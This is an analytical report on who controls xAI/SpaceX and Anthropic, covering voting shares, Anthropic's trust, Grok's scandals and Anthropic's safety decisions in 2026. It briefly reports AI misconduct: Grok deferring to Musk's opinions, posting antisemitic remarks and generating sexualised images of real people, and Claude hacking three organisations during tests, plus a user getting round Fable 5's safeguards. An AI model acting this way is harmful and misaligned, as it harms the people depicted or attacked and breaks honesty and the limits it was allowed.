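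In its prospectus, SpaceX defends Musk's control mainly by arguing that it needs him. It called him a driving force behind its growth and said that losing him could seriously disrupt the company. It also argued that his large stake gives him a financial reason to make the company succeed, and that it may fund long-term projects even when others would bring quicker returns. A defender of the limits on lawsuits could point to the Tesla case, in which the owner of nine shares challenged a pay package that other shareholders had approved.

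The Council itself wrote that founder-led companies can create great value and that it did not doubt SpaceX's ability to raise money. Investors then bought $85.7 billion of stock on these terms. But they may have accepted weak rights because they expected a high return. People who will never own SpaceX stock had no say in that decision. Neither the company's defence nor the Council's objections address whether Musk's control makes Grok safer.

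### Grok's antisemitic posts

Most of the evidence on Grok predates the listing. Grok's two best-known failures happened while xAI was a private company under Musk's control, so SpaceX's charter and bylaws cannot have caused them.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in replies to users on X. xAI deleted posts and apologised. It explained that an update to the software around the model, active for about 16 hours, had made Grok copy the views of people it was answering, including extremists. Shortly before the incident, xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users.

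xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the next day. A company with a more cautious leader might have waited until it understood what had gone wrong, though xAI blamed the update rather than the underlying model.

Users soon noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI confirmed the behaviour, said Grok had reasoned that it should agree with its maker, and changed the model's instructions. There is no evidence that Musk asked for the behaviour, but it shows that a founder's views can affect a model's answers without an order from him.

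### Sexualised images and the regulators' response

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or with few clothes. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children. Nobody seriously disputes that there were a great many such images.

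On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's replies to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia still blocked Grok within days, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. The European Commission opened an investigation later that month.

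Opening an investigation does not establish that X or xAI broke the law. Musk accused critics of looking for an excuse to censor X, and said he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok. That denial did not address images of people in underwear or swimwear, which were the subject of many of the complaints.

The order of events suggests that government pressure forced the change. X's first step left the feature available to anyone who paid, and the company went further only after two countries had blocked Grok and regulators had begun to act. Shareholders played no visible part. Musk's votes can protect him from other investors, but governments can still block a product or fine a company.

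### What people inside xAI have alleged

In February 2026 The Verge published accounts by anonymous former xAI employees who said the company had neglected safety. One said Musk wanted Grok to be less restrained because he saw safety measures as a form of censorship. These claims fit xAI's July 2025 instructions to Grok and Musk's public complaints about censorship, but they do not prove that he ordered any particular safeguard removed.

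Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at xAI. Engineers may take the dangers of what they build more seriously if they cannot leave them to another department. But someone also has to be able to delay a launch when the engineers disagree or are in a hurry. If no safety team has that authority, the decision goes to managers and finally to Musk.

By that month, six of the 11 people who founded xAI with Musk had left. Not all of them left over safety. Greg Yang cited illness, for example, and Igor Babuschkin left to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, among other things. The departures left Musk with fewer colleagues who had enough standing to argue with him. They did not threaten his position, whereas OpenAI employees defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to resign en masse.

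Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on 9 June, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. He alleges that he repeatedly warned that neglecting Grok's safety would lead xAI to break the law, for example by helping to spread weapons of mass destruction.

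According to Kim, Musk expected xAI to run proper safety tests, but Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored those instructions. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. The claims in the lawsuit, in which Kim is seeking damages, remain allegations. He now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI.

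Kim's account and the former employees' account can both be true. Musk may want tests for weapons risks while disliking limits on what Grok can say or draw. If Kim is right, xAI failed to do what its controlling shareholder wanted. A founder who runs several companies cannot check whether each manager follows instructions, and SpaceX told investors that Musk does not give it his full time. An independent safety committee could help such a founder by reporting problems that his deputies would rather hide.

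xAI does have a safety framework. In August 2025, about six weeks after the antisemitic posts, it published a Risk Management Framework that covers help with weapons and cyberattacks and the danger of losing control of a model. Before releasing a model, xAI aims for it to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of dangerous questions. It also aims for the model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The second target is very weak, since a model could meet it while lying in 49% of the test's cases.

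These targets would not have prevented either of Grok's public failures, because they do not measure hateful posts or sexualised images. Kim says he lost his job within weeks of the framework's publication. His claims, if proven, would be evidence that xAI did not take its written commitments seriously. Without such proof, outsiders must rely mainly on the company's own account of how it applies those commitments.

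### Musk's own case for control that can be taken away

Musk has argued that a founder should be removable, at least at Tesla. In early 2024 he said he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes to develop its AI and robots. On an earnings call in July 2025 he said, without giving a percentage, that he wanted enough control to steer Tesla well, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

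This is a reasonable answer to both sides of the dispute over founder control. With 25% of the votes, Musk could probably defeat an activist investor who wanted quick profits, if a fair number of other shareholders agreed with him. If he acted recklessly, the rest could unite and remove him. By the same standard, he has far too much control at SpaceX, where he has 82.3% of the votes and nobody else can remove him.

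Musk could reply that 25% was a compromise, based on what was possible at Tesla rather than what was ideal. Tesla had listed in 2010 with one vote per share, and he said on the same call that the company had looked into giving him super-voting shares but found that it could only issue him more stock. His remark about going crazy is harder to explain this way, because his judgement could fail at SpaceX just as easily as at Tesla.

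A merger may soon make the difference between the two companies irrelevant. In October 2026 Musk announced that both had formed committees of independent directors to study a merger. He and his brother Kimbal cannot take part because they have a conflict of interest, but Ehrenpreis sits on both boards, and both companies count him as independent. Musk said the companies could gain from working together on software for superintelligence, chips and robots.

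Mullick (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*, estimated that Musk would hold 56% of the votes in a combined company. That would be less than he has at SpaceX, because Tesla's shareholders would also get votes, but more than twice what he once asked for at Tesla. If the new company kept SpaceX's charter, Class B shareholders would still elect most of its directors.

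Tesla and SpaceX had not agreed on merger terms as of 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Musk can approve a merger for SpaceX with his own votes, but at Tesla the holders of more than half of all shares must agree. He held just under 20% of Tesla's shares in June. If his shares count towards the total, he still needs the support of investors who hold about another 30%. Those investors can refuse to give him control they could not later take back.

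## Anthropic: how seven founders and a trust share control

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, as Musk does at SpaceX, but those votes cannot elect most of the board. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects three of the seven directors. It also nominates a fourth, who could decide a dispute over safety, but a committee that the founders will probably control must consent to the appointment.

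The founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Tom Brown is chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer and Sam McCandlish is chief architect. Christopher Olah leads research into what happens inside AI models, and Jack Clark runs an in-house institute.

The trust dates from 2023, but the founders' special voting power is much newer. Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing in June 2026 and later published all seven drafts of its prospectus. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the drafts and finds that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reports that by late September Anthropic was asking its shareholders to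 approve the founders' new voting power. Anthropic released the public version of the prospectus on 26 October.

### The five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Class A is for sale to the public. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
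|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
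| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | None |

Class N shares let Amazon and Google own stock in Anthropic without gaining influence over its board. The shares become Class A if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of all the stock.

Class E is the least familiar of the five classes. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees hold Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Class E ends at the same time as Class F.

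Each founder also owns about 240 million shares of ordinary Class A stock. If 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, there are roughly 17 billion shares in all, and the seven founders together own about 10% of them. Each founder's Class A shares carry 1.6% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 11% for all seven, which, added to the 50.1% from Class F, gives them about 61% of the votes when they vote together.

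### How seven founders cast one vote

Class F is a single share whose number of votes changes with the number of Class A shares. If the Class A shares have $A$ votes in total, the Class F share has

$$\frac{0.501}{0.499}A \approx 1.004A.$$

Selling more stock therefore never reduces the founders' percentage of the votes. Unlike Anthropic's founders, Musk and Zuckerberg could in theory lose their majorities if their companies issued enough shares. Class F has 50.1% of the votes that shareholders are entitled to cast, so its share of the votes actually cast rises when other shareholders don't vote. If holders of only 80% of the Class A shares voted, Class F would account for about 56% of the votes cast.

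Each of the seven founders, including Dario Amodei, has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share. Four founders can therefore control the share, although some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Benjamin Mann has no say in Founder LLC, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and the company acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

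Founders who lose a vote inside the LLC can still vote their own Class A shares as they like. But four founders who agreed would have 50.1% of the vote from Class F and another 6.4% from their own stock, enough to win even if the other three founders and every public shareholder opposed them.

A deadlock can happen if one founder abstains or leaves and the other six split evenly. The Class F share then generally follows the Class A vote, provided enough Class A holders take part. If Class A split 60–40, for example, Class F would split the same way, and the Class A majority would win. The founders hold about 22% of the Class A shares, but three on each side would roughly cancel out, so an even split over safety could give investors the deciding vote, if the matter was one for shareholders at all.

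The founders need very little stock to keep this power. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg reported that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. Two percent of 240 million shares is 4.8 million, or about 0.03% of the company. A founder may also keep votes on donated stock. Dario Amodei, for instance, can vote 4.6 million shares that now belong to charitable funds.

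Class F does not expire after a set time. It starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, and Anthropic takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. If only three founders remained, two of them would be a majority and could direct 50.1% of the general vote on most matters. The three together might own less than 0.1% of the company.

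It is less clear how the founders could remove one of their own. A founder who sold nearly all of their stock would lose the vote, but Libnanews describes no procedure for expelling one who kept enough stock to vote. It is also unclear whether a founder would stay in the LLC if the board dismissed them as an executive. This could matter after a dispute over safety, because a dismissed chief executive might keep one of the seven votes.

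### The trust and its directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Its single Class T share entitles it to elect and remove most of the company's directors. The trustees cannot sell the share, which has no expiry date.

In practice, the trust firmly controls only three of the seven board seats, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Shareholders elect another three in a general vote that the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that person can join or leave the board. thezvi also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

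The trust seems to have had a stronger position before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the charter then in force, which let the trust elect four directors. Three were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat was empty.

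Four people serve as trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington.
- Ben Bernanke, an economist, was chairman of the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined on 21 October 2026.

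The fifth seat is vacant. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new members in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Turnover has been quick. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 as two of the original trustees left, and he was no longer a trustee by the time Stubbs arrived.

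The rules for changing the trust's powers are only partly public. Under the charter that loops described, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock unless the trust and large majorities of several other classes consented. The agreement that governs the trust is secret, but loops presumes that it allows some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, this is probably the most important use of Class E. The founders would need the support of colleagues, many of whom work for them, but not the support of public shareholders.

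Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission gains control of the Class T share. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. However, the new holder could choose who interpreted those rules.

### If the trust's directors opposed the founders

Suppose tests suggest a new Claude model is dangerous, but Dario Amodei wants to release it and the other founders agree. The trust's three directors want to stop the release, and to dismiss him if he refuses.

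The trust cannot do either itself. It can advise Anthropic's leaders, but it exercises power through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Amodei's decision would therefore stand until the board acted, and he could release the model before the directors met. The directors best placed to act early are Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard names them but does not mention any power to halt a release without the full board.

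With all seven directors present, four votes would normally be enough to stop the release or dismiss Amodei. The trust's directors have three votes. The three directors whom the founders elect would probably oppose them, though they owe duties to the company and could change their minds. The seventh director would then cast the deciding vote. If that director sided with the trust's directors, the motion would pass, and Anthropic's founders could not reverse the decision by replacing the majority, as Zuckerberg could at Meta.

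If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trust would be outvoted. It could replace any of its own three directors who wavered, but it would still have only three votes. Removing the seventh director would require the nominating committee's consent. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, and HeadTopics reports that the founders are likely to control it. The same rule protects a seventh director who sides with the trust, since the founders could not remove that person by a vote alone. They might, however, be able to refuse consent to a new term.

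An empty seventh seat would probably help the founders, because a three–three vote would leave the chief executive's decision in place. Under the old charter, the chief executive could also break ties. Anthropic may have dropped that rule when it listed, and even if it didn't, a court might not let Amodei use the rule to save his own job. If he abstained from the vote on his dismissal, the trust's directors would win three to two.

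If four directors did vote to dismiss Amodei, they could appoint a new chief executive and tell that person to withhold the model. They might also be able to change who sits on the nominating committee, since boards usually choose their own committees. The founders would still control three board seats, and could use one to keep him on the board. Their 50.1% would not let them remove the trust's directors.

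The founders' remaining legal option would be to overrule the trust with employees' support. Their success would depend on how large a majority they needed and how long the process took. Employees might also refuse, because most Class E votes belong to people who have pledged a lot of stock to charity, and some of them might care more about the safety tests than about keeping Amodei.

The founders could also threaten to leave and take staff with them, which is how Altman's supporters defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that during that crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. But Anthropic's share classes cannot stop researchers from resigning. The seven founders run its research and computing as well as its business, so their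 departure might do more damage than Altman's would have done at OpenAI.

Anthropic does have more money to survive such a crisis. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so its board would not immediately need new investors. But it owes around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years under cloud-computing agreements, few of which it can cancel. If it lost its best researchers, it might struggle to earn that much.

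A seventh director who expected a mass resignation might vote with the founders to avoid one. The trust's directors would be most likely to prevail if some founders or many staff agreed with them about the model.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warns that the company's decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic also told investors that it might delay or give up business opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose. Class A shareholders cannot vote the founders out over such a decision.

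The structure also makes a hostile takeover harder. Once Class F ends, Anthropic will have a staggered board, so a buyer could not replace all the directors at once. Anthropic has long warned that AI could fall into the hands of authoritarian governments or criminals, and a takeover is one way that could happen.

Anthropic's division of power has an advantage over Musk's or Zuckerberg's position. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to control the general vote, and he faces directors the founders cannot dismiss. But the seven founders have worked together for years and jointly run the company. If they share a mistaken belief about a model's safety, giving each of them a vote will not correct it. As executives, they also control most of what the trust's directors learn about the model.

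Daniela Amodei's seat on the nominating committee is harder to defend. Anthropic can put her there because it is a controlled company, a status it has because the trust is entitled to elect most of its board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The trust's formal power therefore lets a founder help decide who fills the seat that the trust needs for a majority. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told HeadTopics that the trust could hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

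The trustees may not want such a fight. They have no financial stake in the company, and people of Bernanke's standing do not need Anthropic's approval. But they consult the company when choosing new trustees. None of the four built a career in AI safety either, although the prospectus lists it among the expertise the trust should have. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. A trustee without technical training would find it hard to reject the founders' view of a dangerous test result, unless the trust had its own expert advisers.

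The trust is not publicly known to have used its powers against the founders' wishes, so its independence remains untested. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes expensive.

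## What Anthropic did when its safety commitments were costly

Before going public, Anthropic made several decisions of the kind Kreps has in mind. Its leaders kept some safety commitments at a cost and loosened one of the most important. Founder control deserves credit for a decision only if it was costly, investors wanted something else, and the leaders held out because investors could not remove them.

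Most of these decisions also predate the founders' Class F share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust already limited investors' power over the board, but the founders had no guaranteed majority of the votes. The decisions are therefore better evidence about the seven founders than about the effect of the share.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

The US Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers. In July it signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic, and in September it insisted on access for all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's own court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Defense officials said the two limits were unnecessary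 because both uses were already illegal.

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. The same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work. Amodei still refused to drop the limits, and in early March Hegseth designated the company under two separate laws.

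Hegseth said that every government contractor would have to stop using Claude in any part of its business. This threatened far more than one contract, because sales to businesses made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic replied that he had no authority to require this outside defense contracts.

### What investors wanted from Amodei

Investors intervened in the dispute, according to Reuters' *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards, sources say*, which drew on seven people familiar with the matter. Amodei discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives. Some investors also approached their own contacts in the Trump administration. Investors told Anthropic they supported it but wanted a solution, and some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials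 he should have cultivated, which one person called "an ego and diplomacy problem".

Most of the investors kept quiet in public. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two unnamed people who said that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up at a meeting with Hegseth. But silence did not always mean disagreement, since one investor said that Anthropic had asked for it. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia also objected in writing to the use of such a designation in a contract dispute, without mentioning Anthropic.

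These reports describe pressure to settle, but not a demand to give up either limit or an attempt to remove Amodei. Investors may have held back because they knew they couldn't remove him, which would support the case for protecting leaders. They also had a commercial reason to let him stand firm. Some told Reuters that appearing to give in would alienate employees and the many customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. Claude had just become the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store.

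### Two courts and an uncertain bill

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the one made under a law about the risk that an adversary will compromise a sensitive system. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the person need not intend harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on two earlier episodes. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that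 it would not answer, and Anthropic had complained that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during a battle and get people killed. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required a hostile motive.

The appeals court also rejected the retaliation claim. It concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. As a result, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts, while the California injunction blocks the broader designation. Contractors need to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

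On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed decisions that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

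If the ruling survives, it will matter for any developer that wants to limit military use of its models. A voting majority can stop shareholders from punishing a company for setting such a limit, but the Pentagon can still exclude the company for it, however good the company's motives are.

The dispute's cost is hard to measure. Anthropic claims it lost billions of dollars in business, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate. The $200 million contract was worth only 0.6% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026. Quarterly revenue grew from $11 billion to $17 billion between spring and summer, while the Pentagon's ban was in force. It might have grown faster without the ban, but the publicity may also have helped. When Amodei refused in March, he could not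 have known that the business would do so well. His refusal is the best evidence among Anthropic's decisions that its leaders will risk a great deal of money for a stated limit.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A new version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026, three days before Hegseth's threat. In the earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new one, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company instead put more weight on publishing roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

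Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argued that less careful competitors would carry on and reach dangerous capabilities first. Anthropic would also lose access to the most capable models, which its researchers need to study, and much of its influence over how the industry behaves.

Critics can answer that competition was the whole reason for making the pledge. The new policy calls for a pause only when Anthropic has a comfortable lead and so would give up little by pausing. Other developers can use the same excuse, in which case none of them will pause. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

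No investor is publicly known to have asked for the change, although investors stood to gain from it. Anthropic had raised tens of billions of dollars on the expectation that its sales to businesses would keep growing, and a long pause would have put those sales in doubt. Its leaders could see this without hearing it from an investor, and they faced the same competitors whether or not anyone could vote them out.

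This case is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that founder control protects safety commitments. Anthropic's leaders weakened a central promise even though investors had limited power over the company's board. Freedom from investor control also lets founders drop a commitment they come to think was a mistake, and outside shareholders who disagree can do little about it.

At the listing in November, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and under human control. He said the company would not give in to business or political pressure, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Unlike the February policy, his promise made no exception for a close race, but he made it in a speech, which is easier to go back on than a written policy.

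### Limited access to Mythos, and no image models

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, because attackers could have used it to break into banks or power systems. The company first gave it to selected organisations that could repair their own systems. Some of them reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the organisations have fixed.

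Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but it has not said how much they were worth, and no investor is known to have pressed for a wider release. The company also benefited from its caution, because a model too dangerous to sell freely attracts good publicity and the early users showed what it could do. At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst used it to review eight working systems in 12 days, which would previously have taken a larger team several months. By December, Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.2, to approved government security teams through Amazon's cloud.

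Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, thought the announcement of Mythos was probably somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution. People in the industry had told him the model was useful but not magical. A company can be sincere about a danger and also profit from warning about it, and the limited release would have made sense as caution or as marketing.

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards, to the general public and limited its companion, Mythos 5, to approved users. On 12 June it shut off access to both after the government imposed export controls on them. According to Masnick, a user had found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon alerted the government. If he is right, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, helped bring about a restriction that cost the company money. Defenders of founder control usually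 worry that investors will oppose such restrictions.

Anthropic has also chosen not to build models that generate images or video. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic called these products commercially attractive in its draft prospectus and said it wanted to use its computing power for research and safety instead. The choice has no single date or published cost, and no investor is known to have objected. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has a popular coding assistant to sell, and staying out of image generation let it avoid scandals like the one over Grok's sexualised pictures.

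### The pauses of 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Staff found the intrusions by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company then stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which train models by rewarding successful behaviour. It described both steps in its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

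Anthropic did not say what these pauses cost, and there is no sign that investors resisted them. The pauses probably slowed work on new models, but continuing might have cost more. Another intrusion would have exposed the company to lawsuits and frightened its business customers just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI, whose chief executive has no voting control, also paused training after its own agents misbehaved, so founder control does not seem necessary for this kind of decision.

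On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Amodei announced Anthropic's longest known delay. The company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

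The delay also took up staff time. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Many of the first group had been working on training and running models. Engineers also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

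Amodei argued that a six-week delay was substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic probably lacked the kind of lead that would require it to pause under its February policy, and it waited anyway. This counts in favour of the people in charge. But better security also protects the company's most valuable property, and Amodei announced the delay in an essay calling for laws that would also slow his competitors.

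The founders' voting majority may have had nothing to do with the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote only that "we recently decided" on a higher standard. He did not say who decided, or make clear whether the decision came before the listing. Investors did not visibly object, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), although other news may have caused the rise.

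### Pressure that votes do not remove

Anthropic's founders can outvote its investors, but the company still has to meet its financial obligations. At the end of September 2026, it had about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing power and related infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable. That total covers more than the roughly $450 billion it owes under cloud-computing agreements.

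About $70.7 billion of the total falls due within a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion of revenue over that year, before paying any staff. It can cover the gap for now because its listing and a private share sale raised $107.3 billion. But the full commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic needs much higher sales to meet them, and it expects much of that growth to come from better models.

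A pause therefore costs more as the commitments grow. Over the coming year, Anthropic must pay an average of about $8 billion every six weeks for computing and infrastructure, whether or not it is training a new model. It can use some of the spare capacity to serve customers or do safety research, so a short delay wastes only part of that money. But if a delay lasted a year and competitors released better models, customers might leave while the payments continued.

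Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, mostly or entirely in stock without ordinary voting rights. Both supply it with computing power, and Anthropic is the largest user of Amazon's own AI chips. Google also competes with it through Gemini. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC and Microsoft also bought shares in the private sale. Most of them make chips or parts that AI companies need, and Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI.

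None of these companies can vote the founders out, but they could offer Anthropic worse terms when a contract comes up for renewal, or give scarce chips to another customer first. There is no public evidence that any of them has threatened to do this over a safety decision. Their interests also differ, since a chip supplier gains when Anthropic trains larger models, while Google, as a competitor, might welcome a delay.

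The founders and staff have their own money at stake. The founders sold 23.6 million shares in the listing for nearly $2 billion, and each still holds roughly 240 million. At the closing price on 30 November, a 10% fall in the shares would cost each founder about $2.6 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, so about $500 million of that loss would come out of what each plans to keep and the rest out of what would go to charity. The pledge makes personal greed a less likely motive, but a founder who wants to fund medical research or safety work still has a reason to want a high share price.

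Other employees face a similar conflict. In March, during the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic was arranging for staff to sell shares to investors, much as OpenAI was when its employees demanded Altman's return. Yet investors believed that Anthropic's employees would be angry if Amodei gave in, even though the dispute threatened the value of their stock. Employees can defend a safety commitment by threatening to leave, but that threat will be weaker if many of them come to care more about the share price.

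## The companies compared

Outside shareholders cannot dismiss the chief executive at any of the five American companies described so far, though the reasons differ. The table shows the position in December 2026. Its last column covers derivative suits and, at OpenAI, enforcement by the state.

| Company | Who holds control | Share of votes | Who can remove the chief executive | When control ends | Who can sue |
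|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Control comes from its sole right to appoint directors; it had 26% of the stock in October 2025 | OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation can replace | No set date | Shareholders, who need 2% of the stock for suits over the public purpose; Delaware's attorney general, over the Foundation's duties |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | 52.7% | The board, which the two founders elect | No set date; they would lose their joint majority by selling about 71 million Class B shares | Any shareholder |
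| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | The board, which he elects | No set date; he would lose his majority by selling more than about 110 million Class B shares | Any shareholder |
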